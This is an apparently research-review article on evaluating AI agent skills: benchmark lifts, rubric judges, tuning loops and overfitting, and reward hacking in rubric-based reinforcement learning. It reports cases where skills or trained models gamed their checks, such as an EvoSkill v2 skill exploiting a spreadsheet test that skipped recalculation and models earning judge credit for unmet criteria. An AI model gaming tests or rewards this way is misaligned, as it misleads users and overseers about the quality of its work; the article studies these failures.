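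Several teams have now run SkillsBench, which gives a rough check on its numbers. *SkillsBench* reported that skills raised the score of GPT-5.5 in Codex from 46.8% to 66.5%, a lift of 19.7 points. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) found a lift of 11.9 points for the same pair, from 42.2% to 54.0%. Vals AI's score with skills was 62.6%. Differences in task versions and settings may explain some of this spread. Cheng and colleagues also found a positive average lift in all nine combinations of three models and three harnesses, from 4.6 to 19.5 points. The benefit therefore replicated, but its size is much less certain than a figure like 16.6 points suggests.

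They also found that the same skills helped some combinations and hurt others on 32 of the 87 tasks. With only three runs per condition, chance must account for many of these reversals, because an agent that passes half the time will often pass once in one condition and twice in the other. A task about scheduling exams is a more convincing case. Its skills favoured integer programming, an exact but demanding method. DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Codex passed all three runs without the skills and timed out in all three with them. GPT-5.5 passed all three with the same skills, though in one run it switched to a simpler method when the solver failed.

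### When people write the skill for the task

The most serious objection to SkillsBench is that its skills fit its tasks too well. Li and colleagues require skills to teach a class of problems, and automatic checks reject any that contain a task's file names, expected outputs or exact solution commands. But Evaluating Evals' *SkillsBench Review*, which examined the first version, found that the person who wrote each task had also contributed its skills. One task was to compare hedge fund holdings between the second and third quarters of 2025. Its skill included a script for comparing holdings, and the documentation used the same two quarters.

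*How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives another example, a task to find which days certain river and coastal stations flooded. One of the task's skills has instructions for downloading the water levels, another has the address of the flood thresholds, and a third has code for counting flood days, so together they come close to a written solution.

SkillsBench's selection rules add to the problem by raising the average lift, as Tessl's filtering of tasks did. Its reviewers reject tasks as low-signal if the conditions show no measurable difference. That is reasonable for comparing how well agents use skills, but the 16.6 points are an estimate for tasks where a closely matched skill exists and is likely to matter.

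Liu and colleagues measured how much of the benefit remains in less favourable conditions. They collected about 34,000 public skills and ran 84 SkillsBench tasks three times in each setting.

| What the agent had | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated skills and an order to load them all | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
| Curated skills, to load or ignore | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
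| Search of the collection, with curated skills added | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
| Search of the collection, without curated skills | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| No skills | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

Claude's lift falls from 20 points to 3, and the other two models end slightly below their baselines. Much of the loss happens before the content of the skills matters. When Claude had curated skills but wasn't told to load them, it loaded all of them in only 49% of runs. In the hardest setting, it loaded any skill in only 16%. So the 3-point lift is a fair estimate of how much a large library helped Claude on these tasks, but a poor measure of how good its skills were.

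The same study used Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks whose makers did not have skills in mind, so the tasks were not built around them. Searching the public collection raised Claude's pass rate from 57.7% to 61.4% and Kimi's from 46.6% to 50.6%, while Qwen's fell from 44.7% to 44.2%. Claude reached 65.5% when it first tried each task and then rewrote the skills it had found to suit that task. That last figure probably overstates the benefit of skills, because the baseline agent had no practice attempt.

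*SkillBuffBench* (2026), a benchmark design from the University of Oxford, would make this contrast routine. It compares agents given no skill, agents given a curated skill and agents free to choose from an installed library, and varies whether they remember earlier work. Its designers have not yet published results.

### What ordinary published skills add

Most skills in a registry come without benchmark tasks. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from *Skill-Use*, tested 98 public skills for software work. Each skill was matched with a real code project, and a model wrote ten tasks that the skill should help with, along with tests that run the resulting code. Four combinations of model and harness attempted every task once with the skill and once without, producing 3,920 pairs of attempts. The harness loaded the skill automatically, so agents could not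 overlook it.

On average, agents passed 76.6% of the checks without a skill and 76.9% with one. That gain of 0.3 points is far below the 11.6 points that SkillsBench reports for software. The study measured the share of checks passed and still found almost no improvement, which partly answers the complaint that pass/fail marks hide small gains. The runs with and without a skill got the same score in 69% of pairs. In more than half of those pairs, both runs failed at least one check, so a lack of room for improvement cannot explain the whole result.

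For each skill, Han, Zhang and colleagues estimated how often chance alone would produce an average as far from zero as that of the ten score differences. They labeled a skill helpful or harmful if this probability was below 5%. Four were helpful, two were harmful and 92 had no detectable effect. With 98 skills and a 5% threshold, chance would produce about five such labels even if no skill had any effect. The six labels are therefore weak evidence individually, except for two skills whose effects were large and went in the same direction in all four combinations.

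One of these, viper-configuration, raised scores by 17.7 points. It leads agents to use Viper, a library for reading a program's settings. All 40 runs with the skill used Viper. Without the skill, only 20 of 40 did, and agents often wrote fragile code of their own instead. But the model had written the tasks from the skill, with that library as the expected solution, so some of this gain may be circular, like the gains on Tessl's instruction-following rubric. Tasks written from a skill should favour it, which makes the overall average gain of only 0.3 points more striking.

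The other exception, asyncio-patterns, lowered scores by 17.0 points. A skill with templates for GitHub's automated workflows is a clearer example of how a skill does damage. The task told the agent to put four files in the `ci/` folder. The skill's template used GitHub's standard folder, and Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the template. The model passed all 16 checks without the skill and two with it. A rubric drawn from the skill could have rewarded the agent for choosing the standard folder.

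Han, Zhang and colleagues conclude that a skill's value depends on the model and harness. With the same model, 40 of the 98 skills switched between helping and hurting when the harness changed. But if most effects are close to zero and each run happens only once, random variation would also flip many signs, so this result can't separate the two explanations. A skill for Vitest, a tool that runs tests of JavaScript code, is better evidence for their conclusion. With the skill, GPT-5.4-mini installed the missing software and ran the project's own tests in all ten tasks, up from four, and its score rose by 41 points. The other combinations of model and harness nearly always did this without the skill and showed no reliable gain from it.

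Cheng and colleagues report somewhat more hopeful results for public skills. For the 23 SkillsBench tasks with a single skill, they searched about 37,600 published skills for alternatives and had a model rank the most relevant. They told each agent to use the skill it was given.

| Model and harness | No skill | SkillsBench's skill | Top-ranked public skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 36.2% | 49.3% | 42.0% |
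| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenClaw | 29.0% | 44.9% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B in OpenCode | 17.4% | 18.8% | 14.5% |

A relevant public skill gave GPT-5.5 a little under half the benefit that the benchmark's own skill did, and gave DeepSeek nearly three-quarters. Each percentage comes from 69 runs, so GPT-5.5's 5.8-point gain is four extra passes. Still, the results suggest that public skills can help a capable agent when a good match is selected and the agent uses it.

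The most relevant skill was often not the best choice. One task involved cleaning laboratory data, and the agent had to work out which units the data used from which values were physiologically plausible. The top-ranked skill converted between medical units, but only if the agent already knew which units it had. The second-ranked skill included reference ranges for working them out. Cheng and colleagues then had a model check how fully each skill supported every operation that the task required, and ranked the skills again. Pass rates with the new top-ranked skills were 4.3 to 5.8 percentage points higher, a difference of three to four runs. The researchers had devised the method after seeing results on these same tasks, so it needs to be tested on new ones.

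### Whether any extra text would do

A skill adds text to what the model reads, and running the same tasks with and without the skill cannot show which property of that text helped. Maman suggests two controls. One would put the same instructions directly into the prompt, to test whether the skill format matters. The other would give the agent an equal amount of relevant reference material but no procedure. Li and colleagues acknowledge that SkillsBench has no control matched for length.

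This gap matters more to researchers than to users. A company deciding whether to install a skill wants better work, and if the skill delivers it, why it works is secondary. The reason becomes important when someone wants to write a better skill or choose between a skill and a page of documentation.

Existing results make it unlikely that extra text alone accounts for the gain. The skills that agents wrote for themselves lowered pass rates. On Cheng and colleagues' 23 tasks, the top-ranked public skill did worse than the benchmark's skill for all three models, though both added relevant text. Li and colleagues also report that tasks with very long, comprehensive skills gained only 0.7 points, compared with 19.0 for those with compact ones. But each task has its own fixed set of skills, so the tasks with long skills may be harder, as Maman objected about an earlier version of that comparison.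 A fair comparison would give the same task a short skill in some runs and a long one in others.

### What tests miss

Results-based scoring depends on the quality of its tests, and a skill can be written to match those too. Li and colleagues found that the skills for the ten tasks that gained most had features in common, including details of the file format that the test required. They advise authors to focus on details of this kind that an agent could not infer. Evaluating Evals notes that in the first version, skills sharply reduced failures to meet the output specification, which hints that some of the gain came from better formatting. This helps users whose other software needs that format, but if only the benchmark's test needs it, the skill has gained points much as it would by matching a rubric.

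Tests can also pass work that is plainly wrong. *Who Grades the Graders* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), an audit by Scale AI, used coding models to write 603 programs for marking office work such as spreadsheets and financial memos. Each program gave full marks to a correct reference answer. For 38 tasks, the auditors then changed the most important number in that answer to a wrong one. None of the 38 programs failed the altered answer. Twenty-five still gave it full marks, and 13 detected the error but deducted only 0.4% to 10.7%, because they averaged it with many smaller checks. Weighted-sum scoring has this weakness whether a judge or a program does the marking.

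Scale AI sells evaluations and recommends its own mix of judges and tests, so it has an interest in finding faults with tests alone. The tasks were also office tasks from its training data, so the failure rate may not carry over to SkillsBench, where people reviewed each task. The problem is a more direct concern for SWE-Skills-Bench, where a model wrote the tests and human review is still to come. If the test used for both runs in a paired comparison misses an error, the comparison won't show the benefit of a skill that prevents it.

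Strict tests cause the opposite problem. In OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, one task requires an agent to find an approval letter among decoys and compile a checklist from ten files. The test makes a single comparison with a reference file and gives 0 or 1. Shi and colleagues report that a leading model got 0 while two weaker models got 1. An agent that does nearly everything right gets the same score as one that never started, so a skill that turns a poor attempt into a nearly complete one shows no improvement.

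In the audit, tests had the clear advantage of consistency. Scale AI's judge scored three identical copies of one piece of work 0, 0.125 and 0.175, while the test program gave all three the same score. The judge also gave a correct financial memo only half marks when the software that passed the memo to the judge left out the charts, and it marked some of the missing charts as correct.

Some work cannot be tested this way. Evaluating Evals gives the example of a lawyer who wants an agent to assess whether a non-compete clause is enforceable. No fixed program can mark the answer, so SkillsBench could not accept the task, and its first version had no legal tasks. For such work, Evaluating Evals recommends either rubrics checked against human ratings or experts who compare two outputs without knowing which agent had the skill.

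## Do skills that please a grader work better?

If rubric scores track usefulness, agents should do better work with the skills that a judge prefers. Defenders of rubrics expect this to be at least roughly true, while people who evaluate skills only by their results doubt it. The answer may depend on whether a skill scores well because it reads well or because someone kept editing it until its score rose.

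### Judging a skill by its text

Tessl's quality score assumes that a judge can recognise a good skill by reading it. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, checked that assumption against measured lift. Their procedure had three steps:

1. A model attempts training tasks in one field, some successfully and some not.
2. A second model, or another copy of the first, reads the record of each attempt and notes up to three patterns to repeat or avoid. It then merges the patterns into a single skill of at most 3,000 characters.
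3. The first model attempts held-out tasks in the same field, with the skill and without it, three times each.

Six models did the tasks and five of them also wrote skills, in five fields: simulated household chores, spreadsheets, software repair, web research and calls to software tools. Skills raised scores in about three-quarters of the 150 combinations of model, skill writer and field, and lowered them in about a quarter. The share of harmful skills ranged from 13% for spreadsheets and software repair to 47% for household chores. Being good at a task did not make a model good at writing skills for it. GPT-5.4 had the highest spreadsheet score without a skill, but the spreadsheet skills it wrote helped least.

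Huang and colleagues then showed GPT-5.4 pairs of skills that different models had written for the same agent and field. They gave it a one-sentence description of the field and asked which skill would produce better performance. They randomised the order of the two skills and took the majority of nine votes for each pair. Across 151 pairs whose lifts differed by more than half a point, GPT-5.4 picked the better skill 46.4% of the time, no better than chance. When the lifts differed by at least five points, it picked the better skill only 15.8% of the time.

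The 15.8% represents only 3 correct choices out of 19 pairs, and the published lifts suggest that about 18 of those pairs came from the spreadsheet tasks. In 11 of the 18, GPT-5.4 or its smaller version had written the worse skill and another company's model had written the better one. Since GPT-5.4 was also the judge, a bias toward its own style could explain part of the result. So there is good evidence that this judge could not identify useful skills unaided, but weaker evidence that skills which read better tend to work worse.

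One pair of spreadsheet skills suggests how the better skills differed. The skill with a lift of 14.7 points warned that formulas written by a script stay uncalculated, so the agent should compute each value in Python and store the result. It also told the agent to delete rows from the bottom up so the remaining row numbers would not shift. The skill with a lift of 4.3 points gave advice such as "Resolve the contract before coding", which is sensible but too abstract to prevent a specific mistake. Layout seems to matter much less than content. Rewriting one skill as a numbered list, bullet points, a checklist or plain prose made no detectable difference to the results.

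The advice about formulas also shows a weakness of measured lift, because the skill probably gained points from how the test handled the file. Someone who opens the finished file in Excel may want formulas that update when the inputs change, and for that person a fixed number is worse. The spreadsheet lifts also shrank when agents worked in a fuller harness. GPT-5.4 gained an average of 6.6 points from three of the writers' skills in the original set-up, but only 0.7 points from skills by the same three in Codex.

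### A rubric built from measured lift

Huang and colleagues next tested whether a rubric could help a model write better skills. They first had GPT-5.4 list what makes a skill good, without showing it any results. It gave seven criteria: clarity, completeness, conciseness, logical structure, formatting, neutral tone and generality. Several of these resemble what registries score. The researchers added the list to the skill-writing model's instructions and tried the new skills in nine combinations of agent and field. On average, agents scored 0.59 points lower with these skills than with skills written without the list.

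That average depends heavily on one result, a 6-point fall for GPT-5.4 on spreadsheets. The other eight combinations gained an average of 0.08 points. This suggests the generic rubric made no reliable difference, which is still a poor result for criteria that sound reasonable.

The researchers built the other rubric from results. GPT-5.4 compared the better and worse skills in 17 pairs with large gaps in lift and condensed the differences into seven candidate criteria. Huang and colleagues then checked how often each criterion favoured the skill with the higher lift, and kept three:

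- Failure mechanism encoding: the skill explains why agents fail at this kind of task.
- Actionable specificity: its steps refer to the actual objects and tools the agent will use.
- High-risk action blacklist: it forbids particular actions that do damage.

With these criteria, the same judge picked the better skill in 73.8% of the 151 pairs. Using the criteria as guidance for writing skills raised scores in all nine combinations, by an average of 1.55 points.

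The 73.8% is probably too optimistic as a forecast for new skills, because the 17 pairs came from the same body of results as the 151. The researchers also chose these three criteria because they agreed with the measured lifts. The three favoured the better skill 65% to 66% of the time, but two of the rejected criteria did so 63% of the time, so another sample of skills might well have produced a different list.

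The 1.55-point gain is stronger evidence because it comes from newly written skills whose effect on performance nobody had yet measured. But the rubric had been developed using the same agents, fields and held-out tasks, so it could be fitted to those tests. The gains were largest on spreadsheets, at 2.3 to 3.7 points, and averaged only 0.7 elsewhere. In two of the nine combinations, the agent still did worse with the improved skill than with no skill. A better test would develop the rubric on some fields and try it on others.

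### Estimating quality from similar skills

Running every skill is expensive, so in *SkillCT*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the outcome of a skill's full assessment from its text. They first assessed 4,098 public skills on nine scales from 0 to 1. Three scores, including one for structural completeness, come from fixed rules applied to the text. Four describe how models respond to the skill, such as whether different models plan similar steps. The last two draw on human judgement about whether the skill's actions fit its goal and whether its scope is sensible.

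For a new skill, SkillCT calculates the three text scores directly and estimates the other six from the eight most similar skills in the collection. If sⱼ is the new skill's textual similarity to skill j, and uⱼ is that skill's score on a given scale, then

estimated score = (s₁u₁ + s₂u₂ + … + s₈u₈) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₈)

Sun and colleagues tried this on 820 skills left out of the collection. The correlation with the full assessment ranged from 0.25, for consistency across models, to 0.67, for handling requests outside the skill's scope. Correlations in this range are useful for a rough first sort of a large registry but too weak to rank individual skills.

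The more basic problem is that SkillCT predicts the result of a full assessment that does not measure lift, and none of the nine scales records whether the agent's finished work was right. Any skill that includes information about constraints gets ten per cent of the structural score, regardless of that information's content. Because similarity depends on shared words, a copy of a good skill with one wrong command would get almost the same estimate as the original.

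Sun and colleagues report one result in favour of such scores. They revised 700 skills to raise their SkillCT scores, and the average rose from 0.81 to 0.85. Agents using the revised skills succeeded at 96.0% of tasks, up from 89.6%, and needed fewer steps. This suggests that filling gaps in a skill's instructions can help. But they did not compare the revised skills with skills that a model had rewritten without the score, and any careful rewrite might have done as well. They also didn't run the tasks without a skill, so we don't know how much the skills improve on having none.

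### Tuning a skill until its score rises

Those 700 skills were revised in a tuning loop, which means running or scoring a skill, editing its text, scoring it again and keeping the version that does better. The model's weights don't change. One public skill, olelehmann100kMRR's *autoresearch*, lets an agent run this whole loop with a checklist. It adapts a method the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used for machine-learning code.

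1. The user supplies three to five example requests and three to six yes/no criteria for a good output.
2. The agent runs the skill on the requests, five times by default, and marks every output on every criterion.
3. It looks for the most common failure and makes one edit to the skill to fix it.
4. It runs the skill again on the same requests and keeps the edit only if the total score rises.
5. It repeats this until the user stops it, the budget runs out, or the pass rate stays at 95% or more for three rounds.

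The skill's own example is a generator of technical diagrams. Each diagram gets one point for each of four criteria: all the text is legible and correctly spelled, the colours are soft, the layout runs in one direction, and there is no numbering. Each round has ten diagrams, so the maximum is 40. The original skill scored 32. Banning step numbers raised the score to 35, replacing "pastel colors" with five exact colour codes raised it to 37, and adding a worked example of a correct diagram raised it to 39.

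This is real progress if the user wants pale, unnumbered diagrams, but none of the criteria cover accuracy. One of the example requests is for a diagram of the relationships in a database, and a diagram that connected the wrong tables could get full marks. The loop also never runs the requests without the skill, so it can't measure how much the skill improves the outputs. And the agent that edits the skill also grades the outputs, which is the kind of self-grading that inflated BuidlGuidl's scores.

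The loop can also accept a useless edit by chance. If each of the 40 answers has an independent 80% chance of being a yes, an edit that changes nothing will still beat a total of 32 about 44% of the time. Luck alone would be very unlikely to produce a 39, so the diagram skill did improve on its criteria overall, but a loop like this will also keep some instructions that do nothing.

The *autoresearch* instructions address some of these dangers. They warn that with more than six criteria a skill starts "parroting eval criteria back", and that a 200-word limit would favour brevity over everything else. They also tell users to write better criteria if the score rises but the work doesn't improve. However, the loop has no step that would detect this. It uses the same example requests throughout, so someone has to notice the problem by reading the outputs.

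### How much of the gain survives on new tasks

Piao, Wang and Chen (2026) measured how well tuned skills work on tasks that weren't used to tune them in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* They compared five tuning methods with a one-shot method, in which a model writes a skill once and never revises it. All six used the same model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, and the same agent on six benchmarks. Each method could use training tasks to develop a skill and separate validation tasks to choose the final version, but it had no access to the held-out tasks until that version was final.

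For each skill, Piao and colleagues calculated a training gain and a held-out gain, each relative to the agent without a skill. Then

retention = held-out gain − training gain

A retention of zero or more means the whole gain carried over. Comparing gains instead of raw scores accounts for one set of tasks being harder than the other.

Of the 36 final skills, 21 improved results on the training tasks. Only 5 of those kept their whole gain on held-out tasks, while 13 kept part of it and 3 kept none. The 21 include three one-shot skills, which never went through a tuning loop. Of the 18 tuned skills, 4 kept their whole gain, 11 kept part and 3 kept none. With 10 of the 36 skills, the agent did worse on held-out tasks than it did with no skill.

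The spreadsheet benchmark had the largest losses. The table gives gains over no skill in percentage points.

| Method | Training gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot skill | +10.0 | +5.0 |
| SkillGen | +12.5 | +5.0 |
| Trace2Skill | +12.5 | +10.0 |
| SkillOpt | +25.0 | +12.5 |
| EvoSkill | +17.5 | +2.5 |
| GEPA | +5.0 | −7.5 |

Each set has 40 tasks, so one task is worth 2.5 points. Even the one-shot skill lost 5 points between the two sets, which suggests that small losses may be due to chance. EvoSkill's 15-point loss is harder to attribute to chance. It ranked second of the six on training scores but fifth on new tasks. SkillOpt also lost half its gain, but it still helped most. A tuned skill can therefore be a reasonable choice even if its training score is badly inflated.

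Four of the six benchmarks use tests, so these losses happen even without a rubric. Tuning on a rubric adds a second risk, that the score measures the wrong thing, and held-out tasks may not reveal it. Three of the five skills that kept their whole gain were on HealthBench, which scores answers to medical questions against rubrics written by physicians. All six HealthBench skills did better than no skill on medical specialties absent from training. They may have taught the agent to research questions better, to answer in a style that the rubrics reward in every specialty, or both. Held-out questions scored in the same way can't separate these effects.

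### How narrow fixes pile up

Piao and colleagues use the term "skill overfitting" for the loss of gains on new tasks. In machine learning, a model overfits when it learns the details of its training examples instead of a more general pattern. A tuning loop is prone to this because it bases each edit on a few failures, but the agent reads the edited skill on every later task.

Two edits from one SkillOpt run show the difference between a general lesson and a narrow one. The tasks involved writing programs in R, a language for statistics. In round 2, SkillOpt added general checks on the files and the number of rows and columns. Training success rose by 2.5 points and held-out success by 10. In round 9, it replaced an instruction to create a summary file when the task requires one with an instruction to always create one. Training success rose by 5 points, so this edit looked better than the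 first on the training tasks, but held-out success fell by 5.

Other overfitted skills contained fixed column names and output files, or a checklist with no indication of when to use it. Piao and colleagues gave these as examples but did not count how often they occurred.

The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol score each finished skill on whether it generalises, says when its rules apply, gives steps an agent can carry out, plans for failures, and is clear and short. In 108 of 126 pairs, the skill with the higher score also did better on held-out tasks. Thirty-six of the pairs involve the researchers' own method, which came first on every benchmark. Even if the scores matched the results in all 36, they also matched in 80% of the other 90.

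This is far better than the chance-level accuracy that Huang and colleagues found. The judge was a newer model, with criteria that covered the faults Piao and colleagues had seen in the skills and an instruction not to reward length or fluency. It did worst on spreadsheets, where it got 13 of 21 pairs right and where the unaided judge had also failed. The two rubrics that worked are also more compatible than they look. A skill can explain exactly how a tool fails, which satisfies the rubric that rewards specific instructions, without naming a file that exists in only one task, which the other rubric would penalise as a hard-coded detail.

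The judge was much less useful inside the loop. Piao and colleagues asked it to predict the effects of 45 single edits. Its predictions correlated at 0.39 with the real change on spreadsheets and at about zero on the R tasks. It predicted that both SkillOpt edits described above would do harm.

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLEVOREG*, tracked the build-up by letting SkillOpt revise a spreadsheet skill through eight passes over 80 training tasks. After each pass, they tested the skill on two held-out sets of 40 tasks. One set had workbooks like those in training. The other had similar tasks but differently built workbooks, with more sheets, merged cells and formulas that refer to other sheets.

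| Passes completed | Familiar workbooks | Unfamiliar workbooks | Length of the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.8% | 12.5% | 1× |
| 4 | 54.2% | 46.7% | 13.9× |
| 8 | 61.7% | 37.5% | 23.6× |

For the first four passes, tuning mostly helped with unfamiliar workbooks. After that, the skill kept growing, and the agent got better at familiar workbooks but worse at unfamiliar ones. Between passes 4 and 8, results on unfamiliar workbooks got worse on 13 tasks and better on 5, a split that chance would produce about one time in ten. This was a single tuning run, so the decline could start at a different pass in another. Even at its longest, the skill remained much better than the original, so these results bear on when to stop tuning.

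### Ways to keep a loop from overfitting

Nie and colleagues' remedy, SkillEvoReg, borrows three ideas from the training of neural networks and adds them to an existing loop:

- Skill dropout hides random parts of the skill while the agent works and the loop drafts an edit, then puts those parts back. This keeps new edits from depending too closely on the exact wording of old ones.
- Complexity control steps in when an edit adds a lot of structure. An editor can keep, merge, rewrite or delete the new instructions and a few related ones, but must leave the rest of the skill alone.
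- Counterexample checks take a task that the agent can do with both the old skill and the new one, and change it in a way that the new edit might not handle. If the agent now fails only with the new skill, the loop gets one chance to repair it.

On spreadsheets, SkillOpt's skill scored 47.0% after eight passes, and the version with SkillEvoReg scored 59.3% at well under half the length. Dropout alone gave 57.5% and complexity control alone 55.5%, while the counterexample checks changed nothing in that run. But the SkillOpt version that did best on the validation tasks scored 54.8%, so going back to an earlier version recovers more than half of the difference.

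The benefits were smaller or mixed elsewhere. On a set of search questions, the two final versions scored within half a point of each other. In a benchmark where agents build up a library of skills, a second round of ordinary tuning lowered success on new tasks from 31.7% to 29.4%, while SkillEvoReg raised it to 33.3%. But SkillEvoReg did worse than either alternative on tasks moved to a new context.

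EvoSkill, by Alzubi, Provenzano and colleagues (2026), studies an agent's failures and writes or edits skills in response. Its successor, *EvoSkill v2*, by Huang, Nama and Alzubi (2026), uses a single agent to rewrite skills. The agent remembers the whole run and can test its explanation of a failure before writing it down. It sees three attempts at each training task, which helps it tell a repeated failure from bad luck. It never sees the validation tasks, the held-out tasks or the program that scores them.

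On SpreadsheetBench v2, a harder set of workbook tasks, the agent passed 126 of 312 held-out attempts with EvoSkill v2's skills, 102 with SkillOpt's and 81 without a skill. But EvoSkill v2 had more information than SkillOpt in that comparison, including the correct workbooks for the training tasks. When both methods learned only whether each attempt had passed, their results were about the same, at 105 and 107 passes.

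Hiding tasks from the loop prevents it from copying their answers, but did not stop overfitting. After two rounds, the number of tasks the agent passed on all three attempts had risen from 10 to 36 out of 57 in the training set and from 5 to 10 out of 57 in the validation set.

EvoSkill v2 also accepts every new version of the skills, which seems to contradict Piao and colleagues' advice to keep an edit only after running it. Huang, Nama and Alzubi argue that scores from single attempts are too noisy for a keep-or-reject rule. Every rejection by the two rival methods in their main runs depended on two tasks or fewer. EvoSkill v2's agent still runs each version and can undo a bad edit later, so both groups rely on running the skill rather than reading it. In one of six runs, choosing the version with the best validation score would have lost 15 held-out passes, and in another it would have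 gained one. These results are too little evidence to settle which rule is better.

Piao and colleagues' own method, GSO, tunes only a short guide to writing skills, then writes a new skill for each task and discards it afterwards. GSO beat the best existing method on all six benchmarks, by 4.3 to 22.5 points. Unlike the other methods, it could also check its output and retry once, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from writing new skills.

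### When held-out tasks are missing or share the same flaw

The largest gain over no skill in these studies, 40.5 points, comes from a design without a held-out check. *CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) pairs a model that writes a skill with another that writes tests for its output. Whenever the output passes those tests, the loop runs the benchmark's hidden tests, which return only a pass or a fail. After a fail, the second model writes harder tests and the first improves the skill. On SkillsBench, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 71.1% of tasks with these skills, 53.5% with skills written by people and 30.6% with no skills.

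Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents can write better skills than people. But the loop tunes a skill for each task using up to five pass/fail results from that task's hidden tests and keeps the best version, and the paper reports results on those same tests. The 71.1% shows that the loop is good at solving a known task, but it is little evidence of how much the skill would help with a new one. Six other models also gained 35 to 44 points from the skills written by Opus, which rules out tricks that work for only one model. But they attempted the same tasks, so a skill that contained most of a solution would have helped them too.

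Held-out tasks also fail to show that a skill exploits a quirk of the training tasks when they share that quirk. Nie and colleagues found an example in a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions. The correct answer to 92 of the 217 test questions was an option stating that a stronger result can be proved. SkillOpt kept adding advice to favour that option, while SkillEvoReg merged the repetitions. After eight passes, SkillOpt's skill scored 36.4% and SkillEvoReg's 30.2%, and those 92 questions accounted for most of SkillEvoReg's late decline. SkillOpt's advice worked on new questions from the same source, but it would not help anyone do mathematics.

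A fault in the scoring program has the same effect. An earlier version of EvoSkill v2 found that the spreadsheet test compared the values stored beside formulas without recalculating the formulas. It wrote a skill telling agents to repair a formula's text and never recalculate the workbook. Held-out workbooks would not have exposed the trick, because the same program scored them. Huang, Nama and Alzubi changed the test so it recalculates every formula.

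## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy a rubric

A tuning loop edits a skill's text a few times, and a person can still read the result. Reinforcement learning optimizes much harder for a rubric score, because it uses the score as a reward and changes the model itself. The model writes several answers to a question, and a judge scores each one against a rubric. The training program then adjusts the model to make answers like those that scored above the question's average more likely, and repeats this for hundreds of steps over thousands of questions. Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not.

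These experiments tested written answers, mostly to medical and scientific questions, from fairly small models without tools, rather than agent skills. Registries score skills in a similar way, using a judge and a weighted sum of criteria. The closest parallel to the training is Tessl's command that rewrites a skill to raise its review score. However, the size of the effects does not transfer to skills, because a skill's author makes far fewer changes than a training run does, and an agent's work often has to pass a test or run on someone's computer, which exposes empty work.

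Skills are more vulnerable than models in training because a skill's author can often read the rubric, while a model in training never sees it and has to discover by trial and error what scores well. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much seeing the rubric helps. An untrained model scored 25% on medical rubrics, and 75% when its instructions included the rubric. A training run in which the model never saw the rubric peaked at 38%.

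A score can rise without the answer improving when the judge credits criteria the answer doesn't meet, the rubric omits something important, or easy criteria make up for a missed critical one.

### HealthBench and the training rubrics

Most of these studies use HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI published in 2025. It has 5,000 conversations about health, each with its own rubric. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped to develop it, and *ClinConsensus* (2026) counts 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. A criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, and the negative ones describe things an answer should not do. For each answer,

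score = 100 × (points of all criteria met, including negative ones) / (sum of all positive points)

If the positive criteria total 20 points, an answer that earns 12 of them but also meets a criterion worth −4 scores 40.

HealthBench also has 34 consensus criteria, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026). These cover general matters such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. A harder subset, HealthBench-Hard, has 1,000 conversations.

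Training requires many more questions than physicians can write rubrics for. Several of the studies below use *RubricHub* (2026), a collection of about 110,000 questions with automatically generated rubrics. Its medical questions average more than 30 criteria each.

### Credit for criteria that an answer does not meet

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in four runs, two on medical questions and two on science questions. In each field, one run used the cheap and relatively weak GPT-4o-mini as its judge, and the other used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the same answers against the same rubrics. Only the judges differed, so any gap between the panel's scores and the training judge's had to come from the judging.

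With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training score kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off. In medicine, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. HealthBench scores, judged by GPT-4.1, showed the same divergence between the two medical runs.

| Training step | Trained with GPT-4o-mini | Trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
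| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

The run with the weak judge lost about a fifth of its gain after step 200, though the model still finished well above its starting point.

The two judges had seemed more alike before training. On a separate set of medical answers labelled by experts, GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 out of 100 for agreement with the experts, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2. Training magnified the difference because it reinforces the answers that a judge scores too generously. The panel's own members scored between 79.7 and 80.9 on these labels, about the same as GPT-OSS-120B. So when the panel rejected credit that GPT-OSS-120B had given, the panel may sometimes have been wrong.

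Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. GPT-5.4 described what went wrong in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three types.

| Type of error | Share | Example of what the criterion required | What the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a requirement counted as all of it | 36.0% | At least three distinct items, each explained | Several relevant examples without all the explanations |
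| Something unstated counted as stated | 34.6% | A recommendation and the reason for it | The recommendation alone |
| A loose match counted as an exact one | 29.4% | One particular concept | A related but different concept |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges, in both fields and throughout training. The model wrote more and more answers that nearly met a criterion, and the judge counted them as meeting it. The model had apparently not found a single trick that fooled the judge. A skill rubric allows the same error when it puts two demands in one criterion, such as saying both when to use the skill and when not to.

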